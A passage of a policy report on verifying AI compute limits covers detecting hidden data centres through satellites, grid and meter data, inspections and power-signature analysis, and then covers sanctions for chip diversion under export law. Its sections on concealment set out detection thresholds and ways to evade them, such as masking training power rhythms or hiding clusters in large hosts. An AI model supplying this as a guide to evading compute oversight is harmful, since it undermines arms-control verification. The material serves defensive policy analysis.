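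Four sites are very few. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The point at which detection fails could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis. Their analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but someone who tried harder, or an intelligence agency with better images, might find smaller sites.

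A regulator would also need to know how often the classifier raises false alarms. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 5,900 false leads.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but these pictures still show only the outside of a building. Unlike satellites, they also need permission to enter a country's airspace, which a government with something to hide can refuse.

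### Deliberate concealment

All these results are for data centres whose owners made no effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner does try to hide a site, nobody can fully rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They describe the uncertainty as large because concealment has received little study. Finding no hidden data centre in satellite images is therefore weak evidence that a determined government has none.

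Inspectors are more likely than satellites to find a large data centre hidden inside another industrial plant, because few plants are big enough to hide one. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW. If the data centre uses at most a fifth of its host's electricity, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide it. These refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and chip factories belong to heavily documented industries, and inspectors could visit them all in a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends inspecting suspect sites, in combination with satellite, aerial and infrared imagery.

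A government could also keep a data centre off the public grid by building it with its own power plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. A state with that technology could run a data centre of this size without it showing up in the grid's electricity records.

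### A 16-chip site on the electricity grid

Electricity records are more promising for finding sites too small to spot by satellite. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, asked whether a regulator could use them to find a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Two eight-chip servers draw about 16 kW in practice, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kW. That is as much as about twenty average American households use, at 1.2 kW each, and the site draws it day and night. Parshall thinks such a cluster is very unlikely to be in a private home, since the home would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year.

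Electricity reaches customers through a branching network. High-voltage lines feed substations, each substation feeds several local lines called feeders, and each feeder supplies many customers through smaller transformers. A typical American feeder carries about 6 MW. Energy that enters a branch must leave it through a customer's meter or be lost as heat in the wires, so an engineer can calculate:

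unexplained load = reading at the start of the line − customers' meters − expected losses

If a feeder receives 6,000 kW, of which customers' meters record 5,800 kW and expected losses account for 170 kW, something is using the other 30 kW without a meter. Repeating the calculation at the next transformers down the line shows which branch it is on. Any error in the estimated losses causes an equal error in the result. In Britain, the uncertainty in annual losses is 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed, which would be 9 to 18 kW on this feeder.

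Looking for sudden changes avoids some of this uncertainty, because a steady error in the estimated losses is the same before and after a site switches on. Parshall tested this on the network of the Caltech campus in California. The load that remained after subtracting the known loads normally fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kW, so a jump of 26 kW would be five to seven times as large. However, ordinary equipment also caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day. A site that was already running when monitoring began would not show up until it stopped or restarted. Nobody has tried the method on a public feeder, where the engineer may have to add up readings from more than a thousand customer meters whose clocks disagree slightly.

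This calculation finds only electricity that nobody pays for. If the owner of a hidden site has an ordinary account, the site's electricity use is recorded both at the start of the line and on the site's meter, and the two cancel out. The regulator then has to look at the site's meter.

A data centre on its own meter stands out because its electricity use barely varies. This is usually measured by the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock has one close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. Most would need only one visit, since a building confirmed as a cold store,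 for example, will probably still be one the next year.

This evidence is weaker for the smallest clusters. Most of the measured buildings were university or public buildings, and even the smallest used nearly twice as much power as a bare 16-chip site. An owner could also avoid the flat pattern by running the chips half the time, but would then need twice as many chips to do the same work.

A site behind a large customer's meter is much harder to find. If a factory averages 200 kW, another 26 kW could be due to a new production line or a hot summer. The factory pays for the electricity, so the feeder calculation shows no missing power. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a hidden site using less than a fifth of its host's power, and that the only way to find one is to visit possible hosts at random.

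### How many visits it would take

About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a 16-chip cluster. To complete 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, an operator would need about 130 such clusters, each in a different host. The number of visits follows from the same reasoning as sampling chips in a data centre:

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Here N is the number of possible hosts, S the number of hidden sites, g the desired chance of finding at least one, and d the chance that a visit to the right building succeeds. If every visit succeeds, d is 1 and the result is:

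235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1/130)] ≈ 5,350 visits in two years

That is fewer than 3,000 a year for a 95% chance. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The table gives Parshall's figures for other training runs, assuming that inspectors know how large each hidden site is.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year | 128-chip sites | Visits a year | 2,048-chip sites | Visits a year |
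|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Smaller training runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites, but an individual site gets easier to find as it grows, because fewer existing facilities are large enough to hide its power use. A cluster of 2,048 chips uses 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites are big enough to mask that.

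In practice, inspectors would not know the size and would have to cover all of them, which would raise the number of visits to about 40,000 a year for 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷.

Two more assumptions make the estimates optimistic. The first is that an inspector in the right building always finds the chips. If the owner can move or disguise them half the time, the chance of finding them on a visit, d, is 0.5, and inspectors need twice as many visits. If the run uses only one or two sites, they need more than twice as many, because they have to go back to buildings they have already checked.

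The other assumption is that meter data rule out every host less than five times the size of the hidden site. Parshall tested a simple version of this check, which flags a customer whose monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of hidden sites in hosts below that size. Those hosts far outnumber the larger ones, so accounting for the misses roughly doubles the pool inspectors have to sample.

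Together, the two corrections multiply the number of visits by about four. Detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread across 16-chip sites would take roughly 10,000 visits a year, or more than 25,000 if inspectors did not know the size of the sites. The higher figure is close to OSHA's entire inspection workload, though better analysis of the meter data should reduce the number of visits needed.

The study also assumes that the meter readings have not been falsified and that the hidden sites use the grid. Both assumptions are reasonable when a government is searching for a private company's sites on its own territory, but not when the suspect is another government, which may own the utility and can build its own generators.

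Finding one site would leave about 129 others running, but it would give inspectors serial numbers to trace, a network connection to follow and people to question. Each host adds someone who might talk, and Parshall notes that electricians, internet providers and maintenance staff might notice an unusual installation. Spreading a project over 130 buildings therefore makes a reward for informants more useful.

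### What utilities have already found

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before, mostly because customers were stealing electricity. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were taking about 850 GWh a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, roughly the same as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro had been catching perhaps a tenth of them each year.

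The utility then installed smart meters and linked 9,116 measuring points across its 1,482 feeders, mostly using equipment already on the grid. It reports that theft fell by more than 80%. However, theft had been falling since 2012, and the utility began comparing whole feeders with customers' meters only around 2015, so most of the drop probably came from the smart meters and the analysis of individual customers and transformers.

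Chelan County in Washington State is a closer precedent, because the hidden cryptocurrency miners there mostly paid their bills. The utility watched for sharp, lasting rises in electricity use, among other methods, and by March 2018 had identified 28 unauthorised mines and shut down 19. It had its own reasons to search, because the mines were straining its equipment and their operators were paying the wrong rate. A hidden AI cluster on an ordinary commercial tariff gives a utility no such reason, so the regulator would have to order the search.

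Utilities also show that large numbers of visits are possible. Endesa, a Spanish power company, made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024, 14 times OSHA's annual total, and found fraud in 17% of them. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for two servers, but utility staff could make the first visit and call an inspector if something looked odd.

China's experience is less encouraging. In 2021 the government banned cryptocurrency mining and ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use, but it evidently did not find every miner, even with far more control over its grid than most governments have. In University of Cambridge data, China's share of Bitcoin computing rose from almost nothing in August 2021 to 22.3% in September, which the university read as a sign of significant underground mining.

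### Telling training from other steady loads

A site that draws steady power may be a cold store, a telephone exchange or a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data centre. A power meter that takes rapid readings might show which sites are training AI models. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results. Power drops by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't follow a shared cycle like this.

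Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter at the edge of a data centre. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts, since every chip has to wait for the slowest one. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies around one cycle per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

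score = (total strength along the path − total steps between frequencies) ÷ 36

Signal strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, and each move to a neighbouring frequency counts as one step, which lowers the score. A training run scores well even if its rhythm drifts, because its strong signal outweighs a few steps. Random fluctuations score badly because no smooth path through them stays on the strong points.

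The method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% when there was no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well. Its strongest form hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still detected 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, the variation also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93%. If large models behave the same way, an operator hiding from the meter would need nearly twice as many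 chips or nearly twice as much time, and either would make the site easier to find by other means. The experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one, so the increase for a large model could be very different.

The biggest weakness is that all the power readings came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues themselves built the part that simulates chips serving users, and they have not compared it with measurements. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so it could mistake other machinery or large batches of ordinary AI work for training. An operator could hide the rhythm by smoothing the load with a large energy store, though a second meter between the store and the chips would still detect it.

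The method is better for checking a known site than for searching a country. Utility meters usually record a reading every 15 minutes, which is about 1,800 times too slow. Parshall added the power traces of real training jobs to real grid recordings and found that a rhythm obvious at a building's own meter could disappear a few levels up the network. Even one false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 feeders would add up to six million a month, too many to manage. A regulator could instead install a fast meter for a day or two at each site that looked suspicious in the slower records.

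### Smaller sites and falling thresholds

Detection gets harder as developers learn to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which implies a tenfold fall in about two years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵. By Parshall's figures for 16-chip sites, finding the operator would then require about 24,000 visits a year, up from about 2,600.

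The draft treaty's prohibition starts even lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Under its drafters' assumptions, a single 16-chip cluster could reach that in two years. To have a 95% chance of finding one such cluster among 235,000 possible hosts in that time, inspectors would have to visit 95% of them. That is about 112,000 visits a year, too many for random inspections to enforce the limit on any plausible budget.

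Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents running on 395 MW by late 2028, or 0.44 kW each, just over a third of today's figure. At that efficiency, a cluster equal to 16 H100s would use about 11 kW with cooling, the same as nine households instead of twenty, so it could be hidden in many more buildings.

Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites don't need the fast connections that normally keep the chips in one building. Satellite images then show no large building. But training this way is somewhat less efficient. It also requires more hosts, so random visits work better against a large run on many small sites than against a small run on a few.

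A memory limit makes it much harder to spread a very large training run across many sites, because each site has to hold a full copy of the model. The draft treaty allows an unregistered cluster at most 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Parshall estimates that an operator within that limit would need about 34,000 16-chip sites for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 1,313 if memory were unlimited. The limit helps less against smaller runs. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it raises the number of sites only from 13 to 15.

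Because of these trends, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a monitoring system do. The regulator therefore gains most by registering chips early, while the clusters that matter are still large.

### Who may read the meters

Electricity records can reveal when people are at home, when a factory adds a night shift and how quickly a business is growing. Parshall leaves aside the legal questions but notes that American law protects commercial customers less strictly than households, and that officials can sometimes inspect businesses with an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one.

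Searching electricity records for high use can put innocent households under suspicion. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of high-use addresses on 90 occasions so that they could look for cannabis growers, according to press reports that Parshall cites. Court filings in a lawsuit against the utility indicate that the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower figure is an average of 3.8 kW, about three times an ordinary household's use. A large family with electric heating and an electric car might exceed it.

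An AI regulator could avoid much of this intrusion by excluding households, since a 16-chip cluster uses far more power than a home. About 1.2 million American commercial and industrial accounts average at least 25.6 kW. Utilities could test those accounts themselves and send the regulator only the names of customers whose power use is high and unusually steady. Some newer meters can do the analysis internally and transmit only the result.

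The law should also fix the threshold, so that officials cannot quietly lower it, as Sacramento's utility apparently did. They will have a reason to ask for a lower threshold as chips become more efficient. If the cluster they are looking for uses 11 kW instead of 26 kW, the search will include many small shops and offices, most of which the higher threshold left out.

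## Sanctions for silence, false reports and diversion

A company that cannot account for 300 chips may have reported late, reported nothing, lied, kept inspectors out or sold the chips to a forbidden buyer. The law should treat these as separate offences, because a regulator will often be able to prove only one. American export law is the best example of how this works, since BIS and prosecutors have already used it in AI chip cases.

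### What the regulator has to prove

| Offence | What the regulator must prove | Does American export law allow a civil fine without proof of intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | The deadline and the date the report arrived | Yes |
| No report | That the company had something to report | Yes |
| False report | That a statement was false or misleading | Yes |
| Obstruction of an inspection | That inspectors had a right to enter or see records, and that the company refused | Yes, if access was a condition of the licence |
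| Diversion | That the chips went to a place, owner or use the licence did not allow | Yes for the exporter; a company that only handled the chips must have known |

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* allows a criminal conviction only with proof that a person acted "willfully," but it doesn't require that proof for most civil fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore fine a company for an honest mistake.

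Lateness is the easiest offence to prove, because the regulator needs only the deadline and the filing date. A missing report is harder to prove, because the regulator must show that the company had something to report. A registry helps, because a seller's report of a delivery is evidence against a buyer that reports nothing.

The rules on false statements also cover statements that were true at first. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, anyone who has made a statement to BIS must correct it immediately on learning of an important change. An exporter breaks this rule if it named a data centre in Johor as the destination, later learns that the chips have left, and does not tell BIS. A company that has told BIS nothing has no general duty to report someone else's violation when it hears of one. The Chip Security Act would create such a duty for some companies.

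Obstruction is the least developed of the five. The export statute does not list refusing an inspection as a separate offence. BIS can subpoena records, and a court can punish a company that defies the subpoena, but this is slow and difficult to do abroad. American chemical weapons regulations (eCFR) are stricter. They punish refusing an inspection separately from failing to report, and they can count a continuing violation as a new one each day. Chip rules should do the same, because an owner with a lot to hide would gladly pay one small fine to keep inspectors out.

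Separate offences help only if the regulator charges them separately. Under its penalty guidance, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction when a case settles early. A company that diverted chips and then lied about it may therefore face no separate charge for the lie, although BIS can increase the penalty for deliberate concealment.

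### The penalties in force

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|
| US export law, civil | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | Exporters and others who deal in controlled goods |
| US export law, criminal | $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison | Anyone who breaks the rules wilfully |
| US Defense Production Act | $10,000 and one year in prison | Anyone who wilfully ignores a mandatory survey |
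| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | Providers of general-purpose AI models that act intentionally or negligently |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large AI developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large AI developers |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists the maximum civil penalty as of January 2025 as a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum is $60 million, twice the shipment's value. The fixed amount applies to a single chip at that price because it is more than twice the chip's value.

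BIS can also issue an order denying a company its export privileges. Other businesses may not take part in controlled exports with that company, so it can lose its suppliers as well as its licences. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company if it needs to prevent an imminent violation. Officials can seize goods being exported illegally, and after a conviction the court takes the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the crime.

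The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on for its 2024 proposal to survey AI developers, has a much lower maximum fine of $10,000, about a third of the price of one H100. The possible prison term gives executives a better reason to answer, but prosecutors would have to prove that an executive had wilfully ignored the survey.

The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. The maximum is the same for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and breaking the rules on models themselves, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by staying silent. But the fines apply to developers of AI models and don't cover a company that only hoards chips. The California and New York laws have the same limitation, and their maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of 33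 H100s.

### What violators have paid

| Case | Value of the goods | Outcome | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, chipmaking equipment, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million fine | 200% |
| Bosch, sensors, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million fine | 50% |
| Californian manufacturer, brushes, 2026 | $400,000 | $1.7 million fine, suspended | 425% |
| GlobalFoundries, silicon wafers, 2024 | $17.1 million | $500,000 fine | 3% |
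| Hao Global, H100s and H200s, 2025 | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas | – |

The first four cases involved sales to companies on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. According to BIS, Applied Materials shipped its machines to South Korea for assembly and then to China without a licence. The company paid the maximum penalty allowed by law. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) reports that BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it on conditions.

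The brush maker's fine, described in KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026), is the largest relative to the value of the goods. Its 18 violations involved sales averaging only about $22,000, and the fixed maximum per violation allows a fine far above that amount. At the other extreme, GlobalFoundries paid 3% of the value of its shipments, by Manufacturing Dive's figures.

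Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called export penalties before the Trump administration "anemic" in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). The GlobalFoundries fine supports that, but BIS imposed its largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million on the disk-drive maker Seagate, in 2023. Penalties later rose, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 according to Torres Trade Law. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress that the total for fiscal 2025 was $192 million, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). The size of the rise therefore depends on what each total includes. The totals are also small enough that one or two cases can make a year's enforcement look tough or lenient.

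None of the fines in the table was for AI chips. In AI chip cases, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals and small companies. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Before the sentencing, FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and the company a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

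In another case, a California court sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison, far below the maximum, for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case is weak evidence of what later sentences will be, particularly when we don't know how many chips were involved.

Other defendants have not been tried. The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes an indictment over 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that allegedly reached China. Officers stopped two further shipments, and the government wants to keep 50 H200s from those shipments, but it cannot seize the 400 A100s. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than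 $300 Million* (2026). The Super Micro indictment is larger still, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* (2026) calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

### When evasion pays

Suppose a company could earn $100 million by diverting chips. If nobody catches it, it keeps the money. If somebody does, it loses the money and pays a penalty. With p as the chance of getting caught:

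expected result = (1 − p) × gain − p × penalty

Evasion pays when this is above zero, which happens when:

p < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a penalty of $10 million, the right-hand side is 100 ÷ 110, so the regulator deters the company only if the chance of catching it is above about 91%. With a penalty of $1 billion, a chance of about 9% is enough.

A high penalty can therefore greatly reduce the number of inspections needed. By Parshall's method, inspectors would need about 5,350 visits in two years for a 95% chance of finding one of 130 hidden 16-chip sites. A 91% chance would take about 4,300 visits, but a 9% chance would take only about 170. Parshall's optimistic assumptions make these figures too low, but the reduction would still be large if the true numbers were several times higher.

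The formula also assumes that the company loses its gain when caught. If it pays the fine but keeps the profit, evasion is profitable whenever p is below gain ÷ penalty. A $10 million fine on a $100 million profit would not deter evasion even if the regulator caught every violator. Taking back the profit should therefore take priority over setting the size of the fine.

The maximum American civil penalty is twice the value of the goods. If m is the violator's profit as a share of that value and p is the chance of being caught, evasion is profitable on average when p is below m ÷ (m + 2). Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of chip smuggling. At that rate, if every detected smuggler paid the maximum, smuggling would be profitable only for those with a margin above 67%.

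After detecting a case, the government still has to prove it and collect the penalty. If it proves half of the cases it detects and collects the full penalty in half of those, the chance of paying falls from 25% to about 6%, and smuggling is profitable at any margin above 13%. Bosch's pre-tax margin on its sensor sales to Huawei was 16%, and a smuggler selling scarce chips would presumably want more than that.

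Peters told Congress that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The maximum penalty would be enough against many established exporters if BIS regularly imposed and collected it. Raising it would do little about smugglers who aren't caught or have no money left.

### Do violators make this calculation?

Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, recount that two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold sensors to Huawei for four years because staff misunderstood an American rule on foreign-made goods. Bosch's export-control team in the United States had two employees. Bosch continued the sales after other companies warned it that the rule might apply, including one that mentioned Seagate's $300 million fine.

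A larger fine cannot deter people who don't know they are breaking the law, although it may lead their employers to hire someone who knows the rules. Bosch has since added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. Clear rules and a call from BIS in the first year might have achieved more with this kind of violator than the fine imposed in the sixth year.

Employees' incentives may also differ from their companies'. A sales manager can receive a bonus for a large order this year, while any fine on the company may come several years later. Applied Materials no longer employs the managers responsible for its illegal shipments. Such employees care more about prison than about a fine on their employer, but to imprison them, prosecutors must prove that they acted wilfully.

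The calculation describes professional smugglers better, except that they can limit their losses. A shell company with $2 million in the bank loses at most $2 million, however large the fine. If its owners have already moved the $100 million gain abroad, they would still be $98 million ahead even if detection were certain. American law partly addresses this. After a conviction, BIS can extend a ban on exports to people and companies connected with the offender through ownership or control. It can also make payment of a fine a condition of keeping a licence for up to two years. JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations* describes an exporter that had 30 days to pay or risk losing its export privileges for a year. That threat works only on a company that wants to keep exporting. With a shell company, the government has to seize the chips before they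 leave or find the people behind it.

### When silence is cheaper than the truth

Suppose a company has secretly sold 1,000 H100s, worth $30 million, and its licence requires a report on its stock every quarter. BIS's guidance sets these upper limits for the starting point of a fine, before other adjustments:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| The company discloses the violation first | $15 million | $30 million |
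| BIS finds out some other way | $30 million | $60 million |

If the company files no report and BIS cannot prove the sale, the maximum penalty is probably $374,474 for each missing report, because a stock report has no transaction value to double. If BIS proves the sale, the penalty in an egregious case could be 160 times that amount. A violator therefore has a reason to stay silent if it believes this will prevent BIS from proving the sale.

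Halving the fine for companies that disclose does not remove this incentive. If the company made a $10 million profit, confessing in an ordinary case costs it $25 million, counting the lost profit, while getting caught costs $40 million. Confessing is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 25 ÷ 40, or 63%. At a 25% chance, the expected cost of silence is $10 million, so BIS would have to waive the whole fine and take only the profit to make confessing equally attractive.

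The Justice Department's policy comes closer to this. The department will not prosecute a company that discloses a violation, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Bosch was the first company to benefit in a national security case. It had to give up $11.4 million in profit, part of which counts towards its fine from BIS. Bosch's conduct was not wilful, however, so someone who diverted chips on purpose has little reason to expect the same treatment. Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that a company that discloses only to BIS generally gets no credit from prosecutors.

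Penalties seem to influence whether companies disclose violations. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), serious disclosures to BIS rose by 30%, and tips about other companies by 20%, in the year after BIS changed its policy to count deliberate silence against a company. BIS was also increasing enforcement, which may explain part of the rise. The law firm Troutman notes that BIS has fined companies that came forward, and that if it does so more aggressively, others may handle problems internally instead of disclosing them.

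### Making silence expensive

A regulator can start with daily fines, as long as the fines don't stop growing too early. In 2025, American companies that filed trade statistics late could owe up to $1,740 a day, but no more than $17,412 per violation, according to *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (Diamond, 2025). A company reaches that limit, which is less than the price of one H100, after ten days, and further delay adds nothing to the fine.

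Daily fines for missing chips should rise with the chips' value. For the company with $30 million of missing chips, a flat fine of $10,000 a day would take more than 16 years to reach the $60 million maximum for diversion. A daily fine of 1% of the chips' value, or $300,000, would reach it in 200 days. An honest owner that cannot find its records needs a way to stop the daily fines, for instance by letting inspectors in and handing over whatever evidence it has.

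A chip's last reply would be followed by 60 days of checks, after which the regulator would presume that the chip had been diverted. If the civil fine is the same for presumed and proven diversion, an owner saves no money by staying silent. The regulator should refund the fine if the chips later turn up.

Suspending licences or supply is faster than imposing a fine because the regulator doesn't have to collect money. BIS could withhold new chips in proportion to the missing ones, so a cloud company with 50 unexplained chips would lose 50 from its next order rather than its whole business. Officials would be more willing to use such a small sanction. A full ban on a large company also hurts its customers and suppliers, which may be one reason BIS suspended the ban on Applied Materials.

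Leniency should then reward companies that confess early. BIS gives credit only if a disclosure arrives before the government has learned of the violation and begun to investigate. A regulator could go further and waive the fine for whichever party to a diversion confesses first, as competition authorities do with cartels. The seller, the freight company and the buyer would each have to worry that another would confess first. The regulator should still always take the profit, because otherwise companies could divert chips, confess and keep the proceeds.

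### Who answers for a chip after it is sold

Nvidia's customers often resell its chips or ship them to others. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that governments and industry had to work together. He believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. He said the same of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, but promised Nvidia would keep looking into it.

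*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang accepted at the hearing that servers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. Both statements can be true, because American law holds Nvidia responsible for a distributor's diversion only if Nvidia knew about it.

Carlo Caro, a strategic analyst, objects to this arrangement. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he argues that Nvidia grew rich on a business that never required it to know where its chips went. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Caro also recalls that in May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion and that buyers monitored themselves carefully.

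The Singapore figures are weaker evidence than they look, because many multinationals send their invoices through one office and a company's accounts don't show what its export-control staff knew about deliveries. Caro's broader criticism is stronger. If liability depends on knowledge, a seller that asks fewer questions runs less risk. Under its guidance, BIS tries to counter this by considering whether a company had reason to know of a violation or had arranged its business so that managers would not find out. But this guidance is for setting the size of a penalty after BIS has established a violation.

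The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (transcript published by Hendrix) and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and also blamed the government for allowing the sales. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, had reported in October that American officials saw gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers. Huang told the committee that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. He also presented its optional Fleet Intelligence software as a tool against smuggling.

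The government could instead make the chip designer pay for every diverted chip, whether or not it knew about the diversion. At $30,000 per chip, the charge for the 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate, would be about $14 billion. Unlike a shell company, Nvidia could pay that, and it would have a strong reason to check its distributors. But the government couldn't charge Nvidia based on an estimate, because it would have to identify each diverted chip. The designer might also have to pay for fraud it had no way to discover, and it might stop selling to small foreign buyers altogether.

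It would be fairer to hold each company responsible for what it can check. A designer can record serial numbers and first buyers, examine unusually large orders and stop supplying a distributor whose chips keep disappearing. A distributor can visit the buyer's data centre before delivering 2,000 chips. An owner can count its chips. Failing to do these things would be an offence, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew about a particular smuggler. Nvidia would then have to show what it had checked, and its executives' beliefs about a customer would matter much less.

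### When the violator is a state

A regulator cannot imprison a government, and a government that is hiding a data centre is unlikely to pay a fine. It can also protect the companies and officials involved by refusing to extradite suspects or admit inspectors. American courts, for example, have no practical power over a defendant who stays in China.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each hold a veto, so the treaty body could not sanction either of them without its consent. Each country would have to respond to the other's violations on its own, by publishing the evidence, stopping inspections on its own territory, restricting trade or withdrawing from the agreement. If it stopped observing its own limits, both sides would lose the benefit of the treaty. That threat is a strong reason not to cheat, but carrying it out would be a poor response to a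 small or ambiguous violation. An agreement should therefore include milder steps for a late declaration or a blocked visit.

Cutting off chips, memory and spare parts is the most natural sanction, because so few companies make them. It would hurt a country without its own chip industry. China would suffer less because Huawei designs AI chips there. Any country could also stockpile parts before breaking the agreement.

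Timing is a bigger problem because an embargo would take months or years to have much effect on chips that a state already holds, while about 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. If a government believes that one finished model would give it a lasting advantage, it may value the gain so highly that no economic penalty would deter it. The other parties could not then rely on the threat of punishment and would have to find the violation early enough to stop the run.

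## How other controlled goods are tracked

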